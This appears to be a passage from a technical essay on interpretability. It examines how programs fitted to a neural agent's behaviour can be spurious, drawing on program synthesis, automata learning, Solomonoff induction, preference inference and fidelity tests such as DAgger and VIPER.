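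Pasupat and Liang used this weakness to remove spurious forms. They generated altered versions of the tables, chose those they expected to be most informative, and asked crowd workers to answer the original questions from them. This eliminated 92.1 percent of the spurious forms. The method worked because the workers understood the questions and could answer them from a new table. Nobody can similarly say what an unfamiliar agent would do, so researchers would have to run the agent in the altered situation.

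The same work also reports how often a system generated no correct program. Pasupat and Liang's previous system generated a correct logical form for only 53.5 percent of the questions. More general rules for building forms raised this to 76 percent. For the other 24 percent, any form the rules produced that gave the right answer was spurious.

*Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables* (2015), the paper on the previous system, notes that when a language allows more complex combinations, more nonsensical forms lead to the right answer. It therefore rejects a score that counts a question as a success if any candidate gives the right answer. To test whether the system could generate correct forms, the researchers instead tried to write them by hand for 200 randomly chosen questions, succeeded for 79 percent, and checked whether the system generated the same forms. The accuracy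 score in the maze papers is the kind they rejected, because it counts a piece as a success if any program fits.

There can be very many spurious programs. *From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) studies a task in which a system reads five instructions and must find a program that carries them out. In one setting, the instructions move people around a stage. For example, the man in the yellow hat moves to the left of the woman in blue. The correct program finds the person with the yellow hat and moves him to the left of the person with the blue shirt. A spurious program moves the person with the red shirt to position 1, which happens to have the same result.

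Guu and colleagues found that, on average, at least 1,600 programs per example produced the right final state, and almost all of them misrepresented the instructions. There are so many because a program can identify each person by shirt, hat or position, and the possibilities multiply with each instruction. Even four ways to get each of the five moves right would give 1,024 programs. Similarly, a maze program can often single out a step by any of several cells.

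Automatic program repair tools change a faulty program until it passes a set of tests, but the change may avoid the fault instead of correcting it. Suppose a program crashes whenever it saves a file, and the tests check only whether it crashes. If the tool deleted the instruction to save, the program would pass every test. The tests lack a check for a saved file, just as the observed states in the maze lack a step with the goal ahead.

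### Which wrong program the search returns

When many programs fit, the one a user sees may depend on which one the search finds first. Guu and colleagues explain why short spurious programs are often found first. Their system builds a program one symbol at a time. The correct program for the man in the yellow hat needs six symbols and the spurious one only four. If the system chose each symbol from ten equally likely options, the spurious program would be 100 times as probable.

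Training can then increase a spurious program's advantage over the correct one. It raises the probability of programs that the search has found and that give the right result, but most of the increase goes to those that are already probable. If the spurious program is a hundred times as probable as the correct one, it receives about 99 percent of the increase. Guu and colleagues reduced the problem by adding random choices to the search and spreading the increase more evenly among the programs that gave the right result.

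Many synthesizers also discard rival programs to save time. *Program Synthesis using Abstraction Refinement* (Wang, Dillig and Singh, 2017) describes a small language in which a program can add 2 or 3 to a number or multiply it by 2 or 3. With at most two such operations, exactly two programs turn 1 into 9. One adds 2 and then multiplies by 3, and the other multiplies by 3 twice. Given the input 2, the first returns 12 and the second returns 18, but if the user has provided only the example with 1 and 9, the synthesizer has no basis for choosing between them.

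Wang and colleagues explain that when several programs give the same outputs on the given inputs, some search methods keep only the first one they find. *TF-Coder* (Shi, Bieber and Singh, 2020) does this in a tool that writes code for manipulating tables of numbers. The tool tries simpler expressions first, according to hand-assigned weights. In the left-bending corridor, a search of this kind would keep whichever of A, B and C it built first, and the user would not learn that the other two existed.

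Wrong programs that fit the examples are less of a problem for a programmer who knows what the code should do. Shi and colleagues observe that one example is usually enough for their tool, because the user can add more numbers to it until the intended pattern is clear. Someone who wants to explain an agent doesn't know the pattern in advance, and the record of the agent's ordinary behaviour wasn't designed to reveal it.

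### Programs fitted to mistakes

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) fitted programs to the wrong answers that people and AI models gave on puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers studied mistakes because a systematic mistake may reveal the rule the solver used, whereas a correct answer gives little evidence of how the solver reached it.

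The method starts from a reference program that solves the puzzle correctly. A large language model receives this program, the puzzle, a description of the programming language and one wrong answer. It proposes changes to a few lines to make the program produce that answer. It makes 15 proposals for each answer, with limits of two, four or eight changed lines. Other software removes lines that no longer affect the result, runs each program on the new grid and keeps those that reproduce the answer. In grids of ten or more cells, up to two cells may differ, to allow for slips such as misplaced clicks.

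The human data came from an existing collection with more than 1,700 participants. After removing near misses, blank grids and copies of grids in the puzzle, LeGris and colleagues had 7,402 wrong attempts at 723 puzzles. The method reproduced 49.1 percent of them, or 42.7 percent if every cell had to match. People had written the reference programs for half of the puzzles. On that half, a search through more than 16 million single-line changes reproduced 25.8 percent of the attempts, about half as many as the language model did.

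These results support the claim that many human mistakes are close to the correct rule, since changing a few lines is often enough to reproduce them. It is harder to tell which changes correspond to what the person did, because the method found a median of two different programs for each distinct wrong answer it reproduced. It found these in only 15 proposals, so many more programs could fit.

Wrong programs are less likely to fit by chance here than in the maze. Even a nine-cell grid with ten possible colours per cell has a billion possible patterns, so a program is very unlikely to reproduce one by luck. But the language model has seen the answer and can adapt its changes to match it. Running the program therefore confirms only that it produces that answer, and the person may have followed a different rule.

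In one puzzle, two features that change together might mislead a person as well as a synthesizer. The correct rule colours the least common shape red and the others blue. A program that colours the rightmost shape red reproduces the most frequent wrong answer. This program works on the first two examples, where the least common shape is on the right, but fails on the third. LeGris and colleagues suggest that people often settle for a rule that explains some of the examples, which seems plausible for this answer.

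Most of the fitted programs provide weaker support for that account. LeGris and colleagues ran them on the examples that participants had seen. They estimated that 77.4 percent of the reproduced attempts corresponded to programs that failed on every example, 20.9 percent to programs that worked on some examples but not all, and 1.7 percent to programs that worked on every example but gave a wrong answer for the new grid. Some people may have applied a good rule badly, or given up and guessed. But if participants tried to find a rule that matched at least one example, many of the programs that failed on every example are probably not the rules they used.

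#### The bias towards short programs

The fitted programs are shorter than the reference programs, which LeGris and colleagues take as evidence that people simplify. However, their method cannot lengthen a program, because the language model replaces lines without adding any and the software then removes unused ones. To estimate this bias, they ran the same procedure with correct answers in place of wrong ones. For the puzzles with human-written reference programs, the programs fitted to wrong answers were 19.1 percent shorter than the reference, and those fitted to correct answers were 5.2 percent shorter. For the other puzzles, where a language model wrote the reference programs, the figures were 24.3 and 2.7 percent.

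The control shows that the method does not shorten every program by the same amount, but the comparison is not entirely fair. The reference program already gives the correct answer, so in the control the language model can keep its steps as they are. To reproduce a wrong answer, the model has to change how the program works, and many earlier lines can then stop affecting the result. In one puzzle, the correct program searches through eight rotations and reflections of a grid, and replacing the search with a single fixed reflection made 14 lines unnecessary. Some of the additional shortening may therefore come from the need to change the answer, whatever rule the person had in mind.

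The same question arises for the AI models. LeGris and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, which both write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and ran GPT-OSS at three levels of effort. The method reproduced between 51.5 and 62.8 percent of the models' wrong answers. On 56 puzzles that people and every version of the models had sometimes got wrong, the programs for Qwen's mistakes were 11.9 percent shorter than the control programs. For GPT-OSS at its lowest effort, which was much less accurate overall, they were 29.3 percent shorter. LeGris and colleagues conclude that systems with fewer resources infer simpler rules. The trend doesn't show that either model carried out the steps in its fitted programs.

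#### A check with known mistakes

LeGris and colleagues also tested the method on mistakes whose cause they knew. They altered reference programs mechanically, checked the results by hand and selected 148 wrong answers. When they allowed up to three changed lines, the method found a program that reproduced the answer in all but one case. It recovered the exact altered program in only about two-thirds of cases.

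In one example, each isolated cell should grow into a three-by-three square of a new colour, but in the wrong answer the middle cell keeps its old colour. The altered program produced this mistake by recolouring only the background cells around the middle, which LeGris and colleagues classify as applying a step to too few cells. An alternative program produces the same grid by leaving out the step that fills the inside of the square, which they classify as omitting a step. When the method found an alternative program, their classifier named the right type of mistake in only 57.3 percent of cases.

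People's real mistakes are probably harder to recover than the artificial ones. Of the 148 artificial mistakes, 124 required changing only one line. For the human mistakes that the method reproduced, the closest programs it found had an average of 2.8 changes, although the search may have missed closer ones. The artificial mistakes also came from programs in the language that the method searches. That language was designed for ARC puzzles, and LeGris and colleagues acknowledge that some of its operations, such as converting one type of data into another, have no clear counterpart in human thought. A participant may have used an idea that the language doesn't contain, in which case every program fitted to their answer is spurious. Tests on artificial mistakes cannot measure how often this happens.

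## Can behaviour alone, or a preference for short programs, single out the right program?

When several programs fit a record of an agent's behaviour, we can test the agent on more inputs, which may rule some programs out, or we can prefer the shortest program that still fits. Mathematicians and psychologists worked out many of the limits of both methods long before anyone fitted programs to neural networks.

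### Experiments on a sealed machine

In "Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956), Edward Moore asked what we can learn about a machine only by giving it inputs and reading its outputs. He considered machines with a finite number of internal states. At each step, such a machine receives an input, gives an output and may move to another state. A maze runner with a limited memory is one example.

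Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a machine if there is no limit on how many states it might have. For any experiment, some other machine would give the same outputs but behave differently later. Suppose we watch a runner for 1,000 steps and it always does what program A does. A runner that counts its steps, follows A for the first 1,000 and then turns left forever would produce the same record. Watching for 2,000 steps would rule out this runner, but not one that changes after 2,000.

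A bound on the number of states excludes the runners that change late, because counting to 1,000 takes about 1,000 states. Moore also showed that if two machines have at most $n$ states each and differ at all, they give different outputs for some sequence of at most $2n-1$ inputs. So if we can restart the runner between tests, we can establish its behaviour completely by trying every sequence of that length. With $m$ different inputs, there are

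$$m^{2n-1}$$

such sequences. For a runner with four possible inputs and two internal states, that is 64. With ten internal states, it is about 275 billion.

Programs in the maze language have no memory, so each has a single internal state. If we knew that the runner also had only one, we could establish its behaviour by trying each of the 3.4 trillion possible inputs once. But behaviour alone can't give us a limit on the number of states, since a runner with many states can behave like one with few for as long as we watch. The size of the network does give a limit, but it is too large to help, since a network that carries 100 numbers of 32 bits each from one step to the next could have $2^{3200}$ states.

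Even a complete experiment would establish only what the machine does, so it could not separate program A from program E.

### Asking for counterexamples

Trying every sequence is wasteful when the machine is simple. In *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987), Dana Angluin described a learner that needs far fewer tests if a teacher answers two kinds of question. The learner can ask for the machine's output on an input sequence, or ask whether a complete hypothesis is correct. If the hypothesis is wrong, the teacher supplies a counterexample, an input sequence on which the hypothesis and the machine differ. The lecture notes *DFA learning* explain that the learner always succeeds and the number of questions grows only as a polynomial in the number of states.

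For example, a runner might turn right at two junctions, left at the third, and then repeat the pattern. The learner starts by testing what the runner does at its first two junctions. It turns right both times, so the learner has no evidence of memory and proposes that the runner always turns right. The teacher answers with a counterexample of three junctions in a row, where the runner turns left at the third.

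The learner now compares the runner's situations by looking two junctions ahead as well as one. At the start, the runner will turn right at the second junction ahead. After one junction, it will turn left at the second junction ahead, so these must be different internal states. After two junctions, it will turn left at the next one, so this is a third state. After three, the turns ahead are the same as at the start. The learner proposes a machine with three states, and the teacher confirms it. Every counterexample reveals at least one state that the learner had missed, so the learner makes fewer wrong proposals than the machine has states.

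We can easily answer a request for a neural agent's output by running the network. A request for a counterexample is much harder to answer, because confirming a hypothesis requires knowing that the network agrees with it on every input. Verification software can sometimes prove this for a small network, but not for a large one. Without such a proof, an exception can be almost impossible to find. Suppose a runner follows A on all but one of the 3.4 trillion possible inputs. A teacher could reveal the exception with one counterexample, but if we can only ask for the runner's actions, we may have to try nearly all the inputs.

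Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, recognised that a human expert may be unable to confirm a hypothesis reliably either, and described random testing as a substitute. The learner draws inputs at random and accepts its hypothesis if it gives the right output for all of them. For the $i$-th hypothesis, the required number of tests is

$$q_i = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\right)$$

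where $\varepsilon$ is the share of wrong outputs that we are willing to tolerate and $\delta$ is the probability that the learner ends up with a hypothesis worse than that. To tolerate 1 percent of wrong outputs with a 5 percent risk, the learner needs 369 tests for its first hypothesis.

Suppose the runner follows A, the learner proposes B, and the goal is directly ahead in one situation out of 1,000. B has about a 69 percent chance of passing all 369 tests. The guarantee still holds, because B is wrong in only 0.1 percent of situations. But B is always wrong about what the runner does when the goal is directly ahead. Researchers who extract automata (machines of Moore's kind) from neural networks also have to approximate the teacher's answer.

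### Anderson's argument about mental images

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether people imagine an object as something like a picture or something more like a list of statements. In one well-known experiment, people judged whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. They took longer when the angles differed more, as if they were turning a picture at a steady speed.

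John Anderson argued in "Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery" (1978) that behaviour could not settle whether mental images are pictures or statements. A representation produces behaviour only together with the processes that use it, so if a theory with pictures makes the right predictions, a theory with statements can make the same ones by using different processes. For example, people take longer to match two views of an object when the angle between them is larger, as they would if they were rotating a mental picture. But a process that changed a list of the angles of the object's parts by a few degrees at a time would also take longer for larger differences.

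Anderson gave a general recipe. Suppose the first theory represents an input as $r$ and applies a process $T$ to it. The second theory represents the same input as $f(r)$, where $f$ assigns a different code to each $r$. Its process is

$$T' = f \circ T \circ f^{-1}$$

which means that it translates the code back into $r$, applies $T$ and translates the result into the new code. The two theories then predict the same response to every input.

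Two critics replied in 1979. Frederick Hayes-Roth objected that the second theory works only by translating its codes into those of the first, so it depends on the theory it is supposed to rival. The translation should also take time or effort that an experiment might detect. Zenon Pylyshyn, whose distinction between weak and strong equivalence separates programs A and E, objected that a good theory derives many results from a few fixed assumptions, while the imitation has to copy each result from the theory it imitates.

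These are good objections to the general recipe, but they don't help in simple cases. Suppose one network sets an internal signal to 1 when there is a wall ahead and turns left when the signal is 1, while another uses 0 for a wall and turns left when the signal is 0. The two networks are equally complicated and take the same time, and neither is built from the other.

Anderson allowed that physiological evidence might settle what behaviour could not. Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an automated science of the mind*, take a similar view of software that searches for theories of human thinking. They warn that such a search can produce different programs with the same behaviour, and suggest requiring a program to predict brain recordings as well as choices. If a program calculates how much a person values each option, for instance, researchers can look for a brain signal that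 rises and falls with that value.

### What a preference for short programs guarantees

If behaviour leaves several programs, it seems natural to choose the simplest. Ray Solomonoff made this idea precise in papers published from 1964 onwards. He treated each program $P$ as a string of bits and gave it a prior weight, before any observations, of

$$w(P) = 2^{-\ell(P)}$$

where $\ell(P)$ is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight. When an observation contradicts a program, we drop it, and we predict the next observation by letting the remaining programs vote according to their weights.

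Suppose each symbol in the maze language takes four bits. Program A is then 36 bits long, because it has nine symbols: "if", the comparison, the operation that fetches an object, the map, two coordinates, the wall and two actions. Program D has one symbol and program E has 16.

Solomonoff proved that this way of predicting makes only a limited amount of error in total. In a simplified version of the proof, the runner works like A and the only possible actions are forward and left. We always predict the action with more weight. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, because we drop all the weight that was on the wrong action. The total weight starts at 1 or less and can never fall below A's weight of $2^{-36}$, because nothing the runner does contradicts A. It can therefore halve at most 36 times, so we make at most 36 mistakes, however long the run.

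Solomonoff's full result also covers processes that involve chance. It sets a limit on the expected total error, based on the length of the shortest program for the true process. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* cites this result as a reason to look for concise programs.

The proof covers only the number of wrong predictions, not which program ends up with the most weight. A and E always predict the same action, so A's weight stays about 268 million times E's, however many steps we observe. If the runner works like E, our predictions will be excellent, but nearly all the weight will be on a program with the wrong internal steps.

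We can't tell from the bound when the mistakes will happen either. If the runner works like B and has never had the goal directly ahead, we could predict a million moves correctly and still be wrong the first time it does. The bound also applies only if the true process has a program in the language. Solomonoff used a language that can express every computable process, but nobody can calculate the resulting predictions exactly. The maze language is easier to search, but the bound then doesn't apply to a runner that relies on memory.

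With few observations, a preference for short programs can favour an obviously poor explanation. Programs A and D both fit a record of three forward moves in an open corridor, but D has about 4.3 billion times the weight of A.

#### Paying for exceptions

Minimum description length, a related principle that Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, lets a program make mistakes at a price. We choose the program that minimises

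$$L(P) + L(D \mid P)$$

where $L(P)$ is the length of the program and $L(D \mid P)$ is the number of extra bits needed to reconstruct the actions in the record $D$ with the program's help. In a 50-step run, correcting one mistake takes about 5.6 bits to specify the step and one bit to say which of the other two actions was right. If a runner that follows A turns left only three times in the run, A costs 36 bits, while D costs 4 bits plus about 20 for the corrections. The principle chooses "always go forward" and treats every turn as an exception. With five turns, A becomes slightly cheaper.

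The genetic programming version of the maze method makes a similar trade-off. In its fitness formula, reproducing one more piece is worth 40 units of program size. This is a reasonable way to discourage needlessly long programs, but the value of 40 is a search setting that nobody derived from how the agent works.

### The shortest program depends on the language

As worded, program B needs a "not" that A doesn't need, so it has ten symbols and A has nine:

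```
(if (not (eq-obj? (get map 2 1) empty-obj))
    left-action
    forward-action)
```

This small advantage depends on how B is written. "Go forward if the cell ahead is empty, otherwise turn left" always gives the same action as B and has only nine symbols, so a search that compares the shortest version of each policy would find a tie.

Now add a function called "blocked" to the language, which tests whether the cell ahead is not empty. B becomes "if blocked, turn left, otherwise go forward", and it needs only five symbols:

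```
(if (blocked map) left-action forward-action)
```

A still needs nine, so B now has about 65,000 times the weight of A. The new function can even outweigh evidence against B. Suppose a runner follows A for 50 steps and steps into the goal at the end. B predicts the last step incorrectly, but encoding B with a correction takes about 27 bits, compared with 36 for A, so B is still the better program by minimum description length.

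The choice of language matters less as the record grows. The shortest versions of a program in two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a constant, the length of a translator from one language to the other. Observations eventually outweigh this constant if enough of them are ones on which the candidate programs disagree. But the constant is large compared with the differences in length that matter here. The definition of "blocked" takes seven symbols, while A and B differ by at most one.

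Library learning changes the maze language in this way during the search. In the genetic programming version, Eberhardinger and colleagues note that the learned functions shorten A to three symbols. With the same library, B still needs six. In the workshop paper's library, A and B are each a ready-made function, so neither has an advantage. These differences come only from the language, since the agent is the same in every case.

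The programs that supply these functions may be spurious. B, for instance, fits most short pieces of A's behaviour. If the early searches return B more often than A, "blocked" could enter the library, and later searches would find B sooner because earlier ones had found it. To stop the search from getting stuck, Eberhardinger and colleagues tried limiting the number of new functions to five or accepting only those with fewer than ten elements, but "blocked" would meet both limits.

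### Separating a goal from the way of pursuing it

Preferring simple explanations raises a different problem when an explanation includes a goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) is about AI systems that try to infer what people want from what they do. People make systematic mistakes, so their behaviour depends on both what they want and how well they pursue it.

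Armstrong and Mindermann represent what a person wants by a reward function $R$, which gives a score to each action in each situation. A planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and errors. They assume that the observer already knows the person's entire policy $\pi$, so that further observation is useless. A planner and a reward function explain the policy if

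$$p(R) = \pi$$

Any reward function can satisfy this equation when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. The table applies this argument to a maze runner that follows program A.

| What the runner wants | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| To reach the goal | It looks for a way there, with a limited view and some errors |
| Nothing; every action scores 0 | It follows A whatever the scores are |
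| To do what A does; that action scores 1 and the others 0 | It takes the action with the highest score |
| To avoid what A does; that action scores −1 and the others 0 | It takes the action with the lowest score |
| To stay away from the goal | It reverses all the scores, then chooses as in the top row |

All five rows produce exactly the same behaviour, but only the top one is a sensible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the other four are no more complicated, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something.

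Start with the simplest planner and reward function that explain the policy. A program that describes them needs only a short addition to apply the planner to the reward function, which gives $\pi$. With a few more instructions, it can turn $\pi$ into any of the explanations in the middle three rows. If $c$ is the length of these additions, $K$ stands for Kolmogorov complexity and $p_\pi$ is the planner that always produces $\pi$, then for any $p$ and $R$ that explain the policy

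$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c$$

The same holds for the other two middle rows, so no explanation can be much simpler than these three. The bottom row only adds two minus signs to the top row, so wanting to reach the goal and wanting to stay away from it are about equally simple.

All this assumes a language in which the additions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that we could invent a language that encodes the sensible explanation as "0" and makes all others extremely long, and that nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

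They also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a person is considerably more complex than the strange ones, because it would have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds, which suggests that a sensible explanation contains information that isn't in the behaviour. The conjecture is plausible for people, but for the maze runner, "it wants to reach the goal" might be quite a short explanation. Even then, a preference for simplicity couldn't choose between that explanation and its opposite.

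Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about what people are likely to want or how rational they are, and that we cannot get these from observation or a preference for simplicity. They point out that people often agree about what someone else wants, so people must already share some such assumptions.

#### Programs without goals

Most of this argument doesn't apply to program A as it stands. "Turn left if the cell ahead is a wall" is a policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the policy. It doesn't describe what the runner wants. A and B are different policies, so we can choose between them by placing the goal in front of the runner.

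The argument does apply once the explanation includes a purpose, as in "it turns left at walls in order to reach the exit". Researchers know which reward they used in training, which gives them good reason to suspect that the runner pursues the exit. But that knowledge supports the explanation only if we assume that training gave the runner the goal that the reward was meant to encourage.

Similarly, when behaviour depends on two hidden internal steps, a change in one can cancel a change in the other. This happens when both the reward and the planner are reversed, in Anderson's recipe, and in the two networks with opposite wall signals. A preference for short descriptions gives little reason to choose between those two networks.

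E is seven symbols longer than A, so a preference for short programs clearly favours A. But training adjusts a network's numbers to earn reward, without regard to how many symbols a program takes in the maze language. Training may favour simple networks in some sense, but a rule that is simple for a network to compute could be long in the maze language, and vice versa.

### What a language model brings to the search

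When a large language model writes the candidate programs, it also determines their prior weights, because it is far more likely to write some programs than others. Suppose a researcher asks a model for 100 programs that explain a runner's behaviour in a left-bending corridor, and it writes A 60 times, B 30 times and C 10 times. These frequencies depend on the code and text the model was trained on, the instructions and how the researcher describes the maze. Jagadish and colleagues warn that such searches can inherit strong expectations and stylistic biases from the training data.

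This can be an advantage. An unguided search might well return a program in which the runner turns left because of an empty cell in the far corner of its window, but a language model is unlikely to propose one. If the runner's real rule is one that a programmer might have written, the model may find it quickly.

But a neural network can rely on an odd cue, and the model's expectations then lower the weight of the right program. Published code and tutorials contain many wall-following programs, so a model would probably suggest wall-following even for a runner that does something else. Such a program would be plausible, meaning convincing to people, partly because the model learned from what people write. The model would probably never write E, an awkward way to program a simple rule, and no observation can add weight to a program that is not among the candidates.

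We can check how much a model's prior associations affect which program it writes by changing the names in the description. Replacing "wall" with "object 1" and "goal" with "object 2" doesn't change the runner's behaviour. If the model now writes B more often than A, its earlier preference for A came from the word "wall" rather than the record.

The language model in the 2023 maze papers had a different bias. It was trained on random programs in the maze language, so its bias depended much more on the rules of that language than on how people usually write maze programs.

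### Why it helps to keep several programs

Reporting A, B and C with their weights is more informative than reporting A alone. The method in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* makes this possible because it keeps a weighted set of programs and combines the predictions of the most probable ones. In this example, the weights are 60, 30 and 10 percent both before and after the corridor, which shows that the corridor gave no evidence for choosing between the programs.

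The set also shows where the predictions are uncertain. When the goal is directly ahead, only B turns left, so the combined prediction is 70 percent forward and 30 percent left. A state like this, in which two candidate programs choose different actions, is called a distinguishing input.

Suppose we try it and the runner goes forward. To allow for noise, we give each program's predicted action a probability of 90 percent and each of the other two actions 5 percent. We then multiply the weights of A and C by 0.9 and the weight of B by 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 100 percent, the weights are about 84 percent for A, 14 percent for C and 2 percent for B. The remaining doubt is mostly about C, so the next test should be a wall ahead with the right side open.

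A claim that holds for every program in the set may be safer than any single program. A, B and C all read the cell ahead, so if one of them is correct, the runner's action depends on that cell, though it remains uncertain whether the cell on the right matters. But the percentages only compare programs in the set, which may not include the correct one, so a weight of 84 percent for A does not mean that the network has an 84 percent chance of working like A.

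Observing behaviour can't change the relative probability of two programs that always choose the same action as each other. If the language model had written 59 copies of A for every copy of E, A would remain 59 times as probable as E however much behaviour we observed. That ratio would reflect how the model writes code, and it would be the same whether the runner worked like A or like E.

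## What does accurate prediction in new situations show?

A search can fit a program to every recorded action, but not to actions the agent hasn't taken yet. A harder test is therefore to keep the program unchanged while the agent continues, and count how often the program correctly predicts the agent's actions. This test measures the program's fidelity on new states. What high fidelity rules out depends on where those states come from.

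### Where the test states come from

Most often, researchers keep back part of the agent's record and don't use it in the search. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, did this with decision trees that they fitted to simulated drones. If $H$ is the set of held-out states, $P$ the program and $\pi$ the agent's policy, their measure is

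$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{s \in H}\mathbf{1}[P(s)=\pi(s)]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 if they differ.

Testing on held-out states exposes programs that fit a short record by luck, since a program that guesses among three actions will soon be wrong. It doesn't expose program C if the runner stays in corridors that bend only to the left. Holding out whole runs is a harder test than holding out random steps from runs that the search has seen, because many of those steps will be almost identical to states in the training data. A fidelity of 80 percent may also mean very little, since program D, which always goes forward, achieves it against any runner that goes forward 80 percent of the time.

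We can also let the program control the runner and ask at each step what the agent would have done. Suppose a runner follows A for 100 steps, and step 40 is the only one where the way ahead is blocked and the right side is open. On the agent's run, C is wrong once, so its fidelity is 99 percent. If C controls the runner instead, the runner walks into the wall at step 40. Assuming that this leaves the runner in place, it walks into the wall at every remaining step too, so C agrees with the agent on only 39 of the 100 steps.

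This test exposes errors that lead a program into situations it can't handle, but it can miss others. In a straight corridor of ten cells with the goal just beyond the far end, a runner that follows A reaches the goal in ten moves. B is wrong only on the last move, so its fidelity on that run is 90 percent. If B is in control, it turns left in front of the goal, turns left again at the side wall and walks back. It then shuttles between the two ends forever and disagrees with A only once every 22 steps, so its fidelity rises to about 95 percent even though it never reaches the goal. It therefore helps to compare where the agent and the program end up, as well as their individual actions.

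In a transfer test, researchers keep the program fixed and move the agent to a new environment. A maze with openings on the right would expose C. The test can rule out a program that depends on a peculiarity of the first environment only if the new environment changes that peculiarity. None of these tests can distinguish A from E.

### One wrong answer in 500

If the goal is directly ahead in one state out of 500, B has a fidelity of 99.8 percent against a runner that follows A. But if each run lasts 500 steps and ends at the goal, B is wrong in every run about whether the runner will step into the goal, which is the step that matters most. A test on 500 states drawn at random from many such runs also has about a 37 percent chance of missing the error, because it may not include a state with the goal directly ahead.

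Reporting fidelity separately for each kind of situation would reveal the problem, but only if someone thinks to treat the goal as a separate case. B scores 100 percent when the cell ahead is empty or a wall, and zero when it is the goal.

Farooq and Iqbal examined where their decision trees disagreed with the neural networks. In their main experiment, five drones move around a 20-by-20 grid, exchange messages and try to capture three targets within 200 steps. The trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9 percent of held-out states. Of the disagreements, 68 percent occurred when a drone had at least three others within communication range, and only 7 percent when another drone was within two cells. The 7 percent figure is reassuring only if the drones spent more than 7 percent of their time that close together.

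Farooq and Iqbal also compared outcomes. Their model of the trees gave a 0.3 percent chance of a collision, and the networks collided in 0.2 percent of simulated episodes. For capturing all three targets, the figures were 43.8 and 48.2 percent. So the trees predicted collisions well and complete success less well, which nobody could have told from the fidelity alone. Farooq and Iqbal prove that if the trees have a probability $\hat{p}$ of some bad event, the networks' probability is at most

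$$\hat{p} + T\varepsilon$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ the share of disagreements. With 200 steps and 2.1 percent disagreement, the limit is above 4, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. It is so high because a network that disagrees with its tree on 2.1 percent of steps does so about four times in an episode, and the proof has to allow for any one of these causing a collision.

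The trees' fidelity also depended on the features they could test. Trees that used the drones' raw observations reached only 78.2 percent, and Farooq and Iqbal had to design 50 more informative features to reach 97.9 percent. Even then, each tree contained about 1,800 tests, which a computer can check but few people would read.

### Testing on random inputs

Test states can be generated instead of taken from a recorded run. Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026), in *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*, studied simulated animals that live on a grid and eat grass. Each has a small neural network that receives eleven numbers, including the grass in each direction and the animal's energy and age, and chooses a direction or stays put. The researchers used a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, that had learned from 450,100 random formulas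 to write a formula from example inputs and outputs. To get examples from an animal, they gave its network random numbers between 0 and 1 and recorded its choices.

For one animal, the resulting formula compares the amounts of grass to the left, above and to the right with the animal's age. It predicts that the animal will move towards the most grass, or down if its age is larger than all three amounts. The formula was wrong on three of 512 random inputs.

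Random inputs vary independently, so a formula can't succeed by using a number that merely accompanies the right one, as C does in the corridor. This formula ignores seven of the eleven inputs, and its score is good evidence that they rarely matter across the whole range. But the random inputs may be nothing like the situations the animal meets in its life. If the animal behaved differently when its energy was below 0.5 percent, we would expect only two or three of the 512 random inputs to have energy that low, yet that behaviour might decide whether the animal starves.

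The selection of animals probably helped too. In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues kept 243 of about 5.6 million animals. They discarded any that died early, nearly always took the same action, or chose the most nourishing move less than 75 percent of the time. The animals they kept already behaved somewhat as if they were following a simple rule.

### When the program takes control

A program can agree with an agent in most of the states the agent visits and still fail when it acts in the agent's place. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, turned neural networks into lists of rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. The first rule whose conditions hold decides the action. One of his tasks was CartPole, in which a controller moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. A list of nine rules agreed with the network on about 90 percent of held-out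 states, and its rules resemble the textbook advice to push towards the side where the pole is tipping. When the list controlled the cart, it scored about 210 points, compared with about 490 for the network and the 475 needed to count as solving the task.

The difference was even larger in a simulated Moon landing. As Garrido-Merchán allowed finer distinctions in the rules, they agreed more closely with the network on held-out states, but rule lists fitted only to the network's own flights failed at every level of detail. Small errors led them into states that the network had never visited and that their examples therefore didn't cover.

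The usual remedy is DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. Researchers run the current program, record the action the network would have taken in each state the program reached, add these records to the examples and fit the program again. Verma and colleagues did much the same with their racing car. With DAgger, the landing scores ranged from −201 for the coarsest rules to 155 for the finest, compared with 221 for the network.

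VIPER (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) applies this loop to decision trees and is often used as a baseline in later work. It also gives more weight to states in which, by the network's estimates, the worst action would be much worse than the best, so a small tree gets the important choices right first. This is sensible for a controller, but as an explanation the tree may be least accurate where little is at stake.

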